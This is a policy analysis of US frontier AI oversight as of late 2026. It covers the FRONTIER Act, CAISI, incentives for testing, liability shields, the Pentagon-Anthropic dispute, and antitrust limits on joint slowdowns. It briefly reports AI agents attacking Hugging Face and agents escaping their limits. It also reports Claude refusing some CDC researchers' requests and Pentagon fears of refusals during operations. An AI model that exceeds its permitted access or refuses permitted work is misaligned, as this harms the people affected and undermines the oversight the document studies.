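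The bill would also limit the government. Its emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there was no time, and it could have a hearing within 30 days of asking for one. A first order would last at most 45 days. An action such as the June letter to Anthropic would be unenforceable if it rested on that kind of risk. But the letter cited possible diversion to foreign military intelligence, so a future secretary could argue that the limit did not apply.

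This bill could give NIST's guidance legal force in two ways. Developers would have to explain in each safety framework how they incorporate widely accepted practices, and the secretary would have to apply any published testing methods before making the formal finding that supports a final order. CAISI's document on measuring uplift is voluntary, but a final version could become part of the evidence for suspending a model.

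The bill does not require government testing, so developers could still decline to give CAISI a model. It also contains no money for CAISI. When the sponsors split the June discussion draft into separate bills, they put the funding in another one, H.R. 9363.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363 in June. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, write CAISI into law, and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, the amount in the June draft, but withdrew the amendment because he did not yet know the right figure. The $20 million is less than a third of the Federation of American Scientists memo's lowest estimate of an adequate center's annual cost. Congress would still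 have to appropriate the money separately.

A House Science Committee record shows that members also added a task for CAISI, evaluating trends in AI that does AI research on its own. They did not add money for it. None of the bills in the package had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Some other bills would go further. A 2025 bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Republican Senate leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar are reviving an older bill, and WLRN cites reports that drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms. By contrast, the White House's March 2026 framework opposed a new federal body to write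 rules for AI in general and favored industry-led standards, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). The Frontier Act would create an under secretary for AI security to write regulations for the largest developers, which fits poorly with that framework.

### The case for waiting

Critics argue that early legislation will lock in today's understanding. Under the Frontier Act, for example, the under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If dangerous models become cheaper to train, as Anthropic expects, smaller developers would stay outside the rules until Congress amended the law.

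Congress can also impose a duty before anyone agrees on what it means. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Loss of control and AI that improves itself are even harder to define and measure.

Fathom replies that Congress can set the goal and leave the tests to licensed verifiers, who can improve their methods and can lose their licenses if those methods fail. This deals with outdated tests but not outdated thresholds. Verifiers would also depend on developers for business. To counter this, the bill would require them to send their reports straight to the government and show their independence from the industry. Fathom has an obvious interest in the market this would create.

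The Frontier Act avoids the mistake of limiting critical safety incidents to events that cause harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four qualifying events require no harm, so a developer would have to report a stolen model before anyone misused it.

David Sacks's objection that audits favor established companies is weaker against this bill, because a developer would need an annual audit only after spending $1 billion in 36 months. If each audit cost $5 million, three would add 1.5% to that spending. A shortage of qualified auditors would be a more serious burden for a newcomer. Parts of the industry did object to the June draft's audits and data sharing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

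The arguments for delay are stronger for some duties than for others. Companies have published safety frameworks and model reports for years, so Congress has working examples to copy. The Institute for Security and Technology considers requirements to publish these documents the easiest to put into practice. Methods for judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate are much less mature. The Frontier Act partly reflects this difference. Frameworks would be due within a year of enactment, while adequacy assessments would start up to a year after the first verifier is licensed.

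The preemption clause, which would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in the same areas, has no such delay. It also has no end date, whereas the June draft's freeze on state laws would have lasted three years. SB 53 could therefore stop applying on the day the president signed the bill, while the federal duty to follow a framework might not begin until a year later. In the meantime, following a safety framework would again be voluntary for developers.

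Trahan's rewrite has narrower preemption, so it would avoid most of that gap. Lau and colleagues report that it would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. They also report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte.

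## What incentives can and cannot buy

Even if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, companies will still choose whether to let CAISI test their models. Officials who want more testing than companies volunteer for can offer incentives, which make an action more beneficial or less burdensome but leave companies free to refuse.

Suppose outside testing costs a developer 12, counting staff time and a delayed release. A company that gains 14 from the test, through customers' trust and early warning of flaws, will test anyway. A company that gains 8 won't test on its own, but will if the government adds a reward of 5. A company that gains 3 will refuse even with the reward, because 3 plus 5 is less than 12. The reward changes the behaviour only of companies that gain between 7 and 12, but the government also has to pay the companies that gain more.

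### Paying for what would have happened anyway

Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the program. Suppose a government offers ten companies a reward of 5 each for outside testing. Six would have tested anyway, the reward persuades two more, and two refuse. Participation is 80%, but the government has spent 40 to add two companies, or 20 for each, which is four times the advertised reward.

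The companies that refuse testing may also be the most dangerous, since a developer with weak safeguards has the most to fear from a test. Suppose the two companies that refuse account for half of the total risk and the other eight share the rest equally.

| | Share of companies | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Would have tested anyway | 60% | 37.5% |
| Tested because of the reward | 20% | 12.5% |
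| Refused | 20% | 50% |

Half of the problem remains, not the fifth one would infer from the participation figure. Testing also removes only part of a company's risk. If it removes a fifth, the program has cut total risk by 2.5%.

A bigger reward might be better value. Suppose the refusers would accept 15 each, and the government has to pay every company the same. The total cost would rise from 40 to 150, or 55 for each of the two extra companies. That extra 110 would cover half the risk, while the first 40 covered an eighth. Paying 15 only to the two refusers would cost 30, but the other companies would learn that they could get more by holding out.

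Like the 33/50 program for toxic chemicals, a new reward for signing a government testing agreement could mostly attract companies that were already doing what it required. Five developers already have such agreements, so the program could have five participants on its first day without having led any of them to sign.

The government would get more for its money by rewarding something companies rarely do. Testing a model before the developer's staff use it widely is a good candidate, since OpenAI has said that outside tests of one model finished only after a period of broad internal use.

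### Safety terms in government contracts

Governments buy AI and can write safety terms into their contracts. In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office told federal agencies to require testing before deployment, impact assessments and continuous monitoring for AI uses that could affect people's rights or safety. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Trump Administration Issues AI Memoranda And Executive Order With Government Contracts Impacts*, agencies had until April 3, 2026 to stop using any such system that did not meet these requirements. The memo exempts AI that is part of a national security system.

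The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, put a standard clause for large language models into effect on October 19, 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government can run its own tests for safety, bias and truthfulness, and can suspend a model at any time. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. It must report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

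A contract term has more force than a pledge because a company that breaks it can lose the contract and may owe damages. *GSA's New AI Clause* (Mondaq, 2026), which analyzed an earlier draft of the clause, warned that a contractor who billed the government while breaking it could face triple damages under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

The main weakness of these terms is that they apply only to the product the government buys. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies only when a language model is a material feature of the purchase. It therefore doesn't cover an unreleased model that a developer uses internally. A developer that sells nothing to the government, directly or through contractors, can ignore it.

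### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Companies have sought relief from state AI laws in return for testing. Apart from that relief, the most valuable reward Congress could offer is probably protection from lawsuits. A developer that writes down a flaw in its model creates evidence for anyone who later sues, so the threat of a lawsuit can discourage developers from disclosing flaws. A liability shield removes that threat for companies that disclose.

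The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would offer such a trade. It covers harm from an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. The developer would be immune from civil suits if it did the following:

- published a model card describing the product's training data, tests, limitations and safeguards
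- published the model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape the product's behaviour and the guidance given to the people who rate its answers
- gave professionals clear documentation of known limitations and ways the product fails

Developers could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The shield would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud. Senator Cynthia Lummis, who introduced the bill, stressed that it would not create blanket immunity and that professionals would remain responsible for their advice (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025).

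A developer would also have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity only if the missing update also caused harm. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reported a stricter rule, under which a developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity.

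Whether trading immunity for disclosure makes people safer depends on what lawsuits would have achieved without it. Suppose a diagnostic model misses one kind of tumour, which will cause 10 units of harm. Courts would make the developer pay for 4 of them. With immunity, the developer pays nothing, so it publishes the flaw instead of fixing it, and the warning helps doctors prevent 60% of the harm.

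| Cost of fixing the flaw | Without immunity | With immunity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The developer fixes it, at a total cost of 3 | The developer publishes it, and harm of 4 remains |
| 6 | The developer stays quiet, and harm of 10 follows | The developer publishes it, and harm of 4 remains |

Immunity makes outcomes slightly worse when the fix is cheap, because the threat of a lawsuit would have made the developer fix the flaw anyway. It makes them much better when the fix costs more than the developer would have to pay in court. The exception for recklessness might still prompt some of the cheap fixes, since a court could find it reckless to leave a known, easily fixed flaw in place. Customers might also refuse to buy a model with a published flaw, giving the developer another reason to fix it.

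The example assumes that somebody can act on the warning, as a doctor who knows about the blind spot can by ordering another scan. Nobody can take a similar precaution against a stranger who uses a model to design a pathogen, so disclosure is a poor substitute for care against the most severe risks. The RISE Act would not cover that case, because it is limited to professional use.

There is little direct evidence on either side. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the RISE Act as still in committee, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January. The aviation reporting system shows that people will volunteer a great deal of information in return for a waived penalty. But it waives only the regulator's penalties, a much smaller concession than taking away an injured person's right to sue.

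Illinois offers the best argument that immunity is unnecessary. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the governor signed the state's frontier AI law on July 6. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and hire outside auditors to check that they follow it. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout, although it offered them no general immunity. Lawmakers did add a provision that the bill creates no new right for private citizens to sue, and they delayed its start until 2028. TechNet, an industry group, objected to making private auditors judge safety without national standards.

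So a legislature that can pass a disclosure law can get much of this information without granting companies immunity. Offering immunity makes more sense where such a law has no chance of passing, or for information that companies guard closely, such as the instructions they give to raters.

### Sandboxes, research money and early access

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under official supervision, with some rules relaxed, for a limited time. The Texas law that includes the safe harbor also created a sandbox, in which companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months without certain state licences and must report to the state every quarter. The sandbox is a real incentive for a startup whose AI medical adviser might otherwise need a licence. It offers much less to a frontier developer, because no federal law stops such a company from releasing a model. Sandboxes offer more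 where the rules are stricter, as in the European Union, whose AI Act requires member states to set them up.

Grants and computing access can lead to research that would not otherwise happen, because many academics who study AI safety cannot afford the computing power for large experiments. In 2025 UK AISI started the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on keeping AI systems under control and offers computing power to some of the researchers. But such support doesn't oblige developers to use the results.

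Paying developers to change their research would cost far more. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that if AI systems that automate AI research pass a danger threshold, the government should give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safer uses. Fist and colleagues note that most information about this research is private or disclosed only in a limited way, so officials would have trouble telling whether a company had moved anything. The payments would also go mainly to the companies doing most of the risky work. Fist and colleagues say that policy should not put cautious developers at a disadvantage, so the payments would also have to reward companies that had never started such work.

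Early access costs the government almost nothing. A bank or software company that becomes a trusted partner can use a powerful hacking model to find its own flaws before attackers have a similar tool. Officials could require precautions for that status, such as secure storage and a log of every user. The developer also benefits, because it helps choose the partners under the June 2026 order. But part of the value of early access is getting the model before competitors, and that advantage shrinks as more companies qualify. Officials who control the list can also use it to reward their friends.

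A good test result could also become valuable elsewhere in government. Trump's AI Action Plan tells regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, according to Tom's Hardware. If a bank regulator accepted a CAISI evaluation as evidence that a model was safe to use, developers would have a commercial reason to seek one.

### Effort moves to what officials count

A reward for something measurable can draw effort away from things that nobody measures. Suppose a developer's safety team has 100 working days before a release and plans to spend 40 preparing for outside tests and 60 monitoring the company's own AI agents. If the government rewards good test results, the team might move 30 days from monitoring to test preparation. The results improve and officials record a success, but the company now spends half as much time looking for the kind of behaviour that led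 to the Hugging Face break-in.

The RISE Act has two weaknesses of this kind. A model card would have to be as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so thin model cards would qualify if every company published them. And the duty to report a new failure begins when the developer discovers it, so a company that looks less hard for failures has fewer to report. The Texas safe harbor handles the second problem better because it rewards companies for looking.

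Unpredictable checks also help. If evaluators can ask for any record from the past six months, the team cannot tell in advance which work they will examine. But developers have been slowest to grant this kind of access.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government that depends on a supplier may hesitate to press it about safety. In February 2026, Claude was the only AI model on the US military's classified systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safeguards row*, which drew on an Axios report. A Pentagon official told Axios that removing it would be enormously painful. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, but it wanted fewer restrictions on the model.

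The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, that the Pentagon gave Anthropic in July 2025. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

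The Pentagon argued that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military fights within the law. It also feared that a model might refuse a task during an operation. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Pentagon said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more generally that a supplier able to withhold critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

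Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or switch it off. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It had also resolved the refusals, which came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and told the Pentagon that it had no objection to the operation.

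On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

The Pentagon imposed the supply chain label under two different laws, and two courts have since disagreed about it. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority held that the law in that case doesn't require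 the supplier to have acted maliciously, and found the Pentagon's fear of refusals during active operations reasonable (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

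The Pentagon readily threatened its supplier but found the threat hard to carry out. It gave itself six months to stop using Claude. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, one of its under secretaries emailed Anthropic about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here". By April, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos.

In AI oversight, what the government pushes for matters more than how hard it pushes. A department that wants to use a model as fully as possible is badly placed to insist on limits to that use. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to remove such limits, according to the Axios report. Anthropic could afford to lose the agreement, which was worth at most about $100 million a year on average, or 0.7% of its reported annual revenue of $14 billion. The ban on business with military contractors was far more dangerous.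 Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both would have hurt a smaller company that depended on federal work much more.

A week after the ban, GSA proposed similar terms for every AI vendor in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of its contract clause. The draft gave the government a licence to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose" and provided that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of its vendor's discretionary policies. But it also required vendors to report any change that weakened their safety guardrails. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA pulled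 back the broad licence in June after heavy criticism from industry. The clause now in force still overrides a vendor's commercial terms where the two conflict. GSA adopted it as an exception to its regulations, so officials can withdraw it, including its safety terms, without asking Congress.

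## Public-private partnerships, capture and antitrust limits

In a public-private partnership, the government and a developer do a job together, whereas under a contract or a reward they are two parties to a bargain. Both partners contribute something, such as staff, data or money, and both have a say in the decisions. In oversight, one side judges the other. For example, officials and a developer might write a method for measuring uplift together as partners, but the officials are exercising oversight when they use it to decide that the developer's model is dangerous.

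BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) similarly distinguishes review, which lets officials and companies exchange information and spot risks, from accountability, which also requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation. BBB National Programs argues that industry self-regulation should fill the gap between the two, but it runs such schemes and so has an interest in that conclusion.

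### One body doing both jobs

CAISI both partners with the AI industry and tests its models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes CAISI as the industry's main liaison in the federal government for testing, joint research and best practices.

Suppose CAISI is halfway through a year of joint research with a developer when its testers find that the developer's new model helps novices make a pathogen. If CAISI reports this bluntly, the company could withdraw its engineers and withhold its next model. The testers could soften the report without being dishonest, by giving the company the benefit of the doubt on a few points. The SEC's bank supervisors had a similar reason to be lenient with firms that could leave their program.

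Congress has split up a body like this before. A 1974 law abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulating to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But CAISI is small, and its testers learn a lot from working with developers, so two smaller bodies might do both jobs worse. CAISI also can't block a release, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors. The conflict between its two jobs would become more serious if Congress gave CAISI's methods legal weight, as the FRONTIER Act would. Until then, a cheaper remedy is to have the testers report to somebody who does not manage the partnerships.

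### Four bodies and their output

Of the four bodies below, only the consortium and the clearinghouse fit the definition of a public-private partnership, though people often call all four partnerships. TRAINS consists entirely of government experts, and the Frontier Model Forum consists entirely of companies.

| | What each side gives | What each side gets | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
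| NIST's AI consortium | Members give expertise, NIST runs the work | NIST gets free advice, members get early influence on guidance | Comments on guidance, October 2026 |
| TRAINS | Agencies give specialists and classified knowledge | CAISI gets better tests, agencies learn what models can do | Named in the May 2026 testing agreements |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies give money, staff and information | Warnings from rivals and a common voice | Announced in February 2026 that members had shared information |
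| Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse | Companies give reports of flaws, government ranks them | Earlier fixes for both | Taking in reports since July 2026 |

NIST launched the consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits, which work in groups on topics such as red-teaming and capability tests. In March 2025 it sent members a revised agreement that dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST wanted and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". Members with different priorities could accept the new terms or leave. A NIST consortium, apparently the same one, commented on the October 2026 incident guidance. Those comments are useful but a modest result for a body of that size.

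The Commerce Department set up TRAINS in November 2024 with experts from the defense, energy, homeland security and health agencies. Companies supply the models but are not members, so they cannot set its agenda. TRAINS has no public record of its own, so outsiders cannot tell how much testing it does.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It has published technical papers on testing and started a research fund with more than $10 million. Its members' agreement to share information about threats may be its most important achievement.

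### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The White House order of June 2 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. Gold Eagle opened on July 14, twelve days late. A flaw passes through it in roughly four steps:

1. Somebody reports the flaw through a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs.
2. Software and analysts check that the flaw is real and that nobody has reported it already.
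3. Engineers from industry and government decide which flaws are most urgent.
4. The clearinghouse sends the details and any fix to software makers and to operators such as banks and utilities.

The Gold Eagle initiative cannot order anyone to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). SC Media expected Anthropic to take part because the company had promised officials early access to its threat reports. Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that officials would not name the companies involved.

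A month after launch, the clearinghouse had published no results, and Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found security experts doubtful. Katie Moussouris, who runs a firm that advises on how to report security flaws, said the institute lacked money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also warned that storing unfixed flaws in one place would attract hackers. A voluntary program can prevent duplicated scanning only among those who join.

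The experts saw more value in the last step. In March the security firm Mandiant found that patches came an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting and can tell a utility which flaw to fix first. The added benefit is still uncertain, because IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard have all started their own projects. Moussouris wanted officials to record a baseline immediately, since otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

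The clearinghouse also depends on a law that may lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of attacks and ways to defend against them. The protection covers lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory enforcement, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that a senior official told reporters at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law is not renewed.

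Congress's latest extension of the cyber sharing law runs only to December 11, 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House put a renewal through 2035 into the annual defense bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the president's AI task force has discussed how infrastructure companies could report flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

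### Three routes to capture

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery or bad faith. Here the likely routes are staff, equipment and agendas.

People who can test frontier models have mostly worked for the companies that make them, and many could go back for higher pay. The White House dealt with this crudely when it removed CAISI's director over his past at Anthropic. Federal ethics rules already provide a narrower approach, under which an official normally has to stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency gives permission. Suppose a center has 20 testers, and 12 of them joined in the past year from four developers, three from each. Banning recent company staff would leave 8 testers, while keeping them only from testing their former employer's models would leave 17 for any of those developers' models.

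Jobs after government are harder to deal with, because a tester who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to be agreeable now. A long ban on working in the industry would deter good recruits. A cooling-off period that stops former testers from representing a company before CAISI would burden them much less, but it would not remove the hope of a job.

Dependence on companies for computing power may be the easiest problem to fix. Hatheway writes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that academics who rely on companies for it ask different questions. METR receives computing credits from the developers it evaluates. Anthropic's June promise to set aside computing power for government testing would help CAISI, but it would also give the company leverage, because it could withhold that computing power. The Federation of American Scientists estimates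 that a testing center needs only a few hundred advanced chips, which Congress could buy. Money cannot secure access to the models themselves without the developer's consent.

The June order lets AI developers help design the testing framework and choose the trusted partners who get early access to a model. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing these partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that companies left off the list may be less prepared for new cyberattacks. That gives companies a reason to lobby for a place on it.

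The best evidence of industry influence is the phone call that led Trump to cancel the first version of the order. The call shows that industry had access to the president, but a captured government would probably not have forced Anthropic to withdraw two models ten days later. Nobody has shown that CAISI softened a finding to please a company, but outsiders could hardly check because the White House stopped it from publishing its assessments. Political interference with CAISI is better documented than industry interference.

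Publishing the terms of each partnership would help against both kinds of pressure. The terms could state who pays, who supplies equipment, who may end the work and who can delay a report. Hatheway proposes going further, with independent research institutes at universities and nonprofits that have their own computing power and a mix of public and philanthropic money. These institutes would still need developers to give them access.

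### Why rivals hesitate to cooperate

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits, and judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages, which makes company lawyers cautious.

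Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that caution about antitrust law may deter joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources even where they would clearly help. Just Security reports that, in off-the-record discussions, employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason for not working together more on security. Startups with small legal budgets may be even more reluctant.

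The Justice Department and the FTC, which share antitrust enforcement, added to the uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They called the guidelines outdated, according to American Action Forum, a think tank. The agencies have since asked the public what should replace them, and CEI, a free-market advocacy group, responded by asking for guidance on AI safety.

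It is hard to tell how much cooperation antitrust law prevents, because companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about their weaknesses and can use the law as a plausible excuse. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information without an antitrust exemption.

Antitrust officials also have reasons to be suspicious of industry cooperation on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers over a joint program on pollution controls, alleging that they had used it to avoid competing to develop the technology and to delay installing it. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing.

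The risk depends mainly on what the companies agree about.

| What rivals agree to do | Antitrust risk | Existing protection |
|---|---|---|
| Share technical signs of a cyberattack | Low | The 2015 cybersecurity law, while it lasts |
| Do joint research on safety tests | Usually modest | The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss |
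| Tell one another their release plans | High | None made for the purpose |
| Wait 60 days before a new model helps build the next | High | None, unless the government sponsors the agreement |

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains the last row. A plaintiff can describe a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or innovation, and the research act only partly protects such an agreement.

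### The suit over slowing down

On September 18, 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement largely in public on September 12, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed it. They claim that subscribers will get less for their money if the products improve more slowly (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

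The plaintiffs' central argument, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, is that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". A 1978 Supreme Court ruling provides precedent for this argument. An engineers' society had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that competitors cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

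Proving an agreement will be harder. Similar behavior is not enough, and the plaintiffs have to show that the companies committed to a common plan. Public endorsements of an essay are weak evidence of that, though courts have sometimes found an agreement where rivals knowingly accepted an invitation to act together. The companies can also argue that they had independent reasons for their actions. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and would have had reason to do so even without competitors. Subscribers would then have to show how much better their chatbots would have been without the agreement, which nobody can measure with much confidence.

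The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Antitrust law generally protects such requests, even from rivals acting together. A mandatory waiting period would therefore let the companies all wait without the antitrust risk of privately agreeing to do so.

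### Waiver, guidance or a sponsored agreement

Amodei anticipated the problem. In his September essay, he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and added that officials would not have to take part. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

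The phrase in Koenig's title comes from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who thought that combining regulation with an antitrust exemption sounded like a way to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, saw no need for an exemption because the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, said any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting.

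In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether companies that coordinate a slower rollout for safety need special protection, or whether existing law can already recognize genuine safety cooperation (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). The panel includes former senior officials from both enforcement agencies. On another occasion, the Chamber asked the panel what new guidelines on cooperation between competitors should cover. Several members first called for restoring safe-harbor guidance, which describes the kinds of cooperation the agencies will not normally challenge.

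In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, so long as companies did not exchange prices, output or business plans. A similar statement could cover AI companies sharing information about ways around safeguards and signs that agents are escaping their limits. A company with a more unusual plan can already ask the Justice Department whether it would sue.

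Guidance would not have stopped the September suit, though, because it only tells companies what the agencies intend to do. Private plaintiffs can still sue, as they could if an agency granted a waiver. Only a statute can give a company a defense against suits by its customers.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from July, contains a narrow antitrust exemption for cooperation on security threats to AI, including stolen model weights, hidden backdoors and mass querying to copy a model's abilities. The exemption would help companies protect their property and would also benefit the public, but it would not cover an agreement among companies to slow AI development.

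Another statute already exists. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act protects voluntary agreements between competitors if the government sponsors them:

1. An agency finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure.
2. Officials draft the agreement with the companies, attend the meetings and keep a full transcript.
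3. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, finds that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose.
4. The government publishes the agreement. It lasts up to five years, while both antitrust agencies monitor it.

A company that follows a voluntary agreement made under section 708 of the Defense Production Act in good faith has a defense against antitrust suits by the government or private plaintiffs. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

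An AI agreement under section 708 could let developers share details of escaped agents, or set a common waiting period before a new model works on its successor. Section 708 would address much of the worry about a private cartel, because officials would attend the meetings and the attorney general would have to justify the restraint. It would require more government involvement than Amodei's waiver, under which officials would not have to attend. The companies also cannot start an agreement without the administration's support. Trump's officials might sponsor one about cyberattacks, but the president opposes a slowdown.
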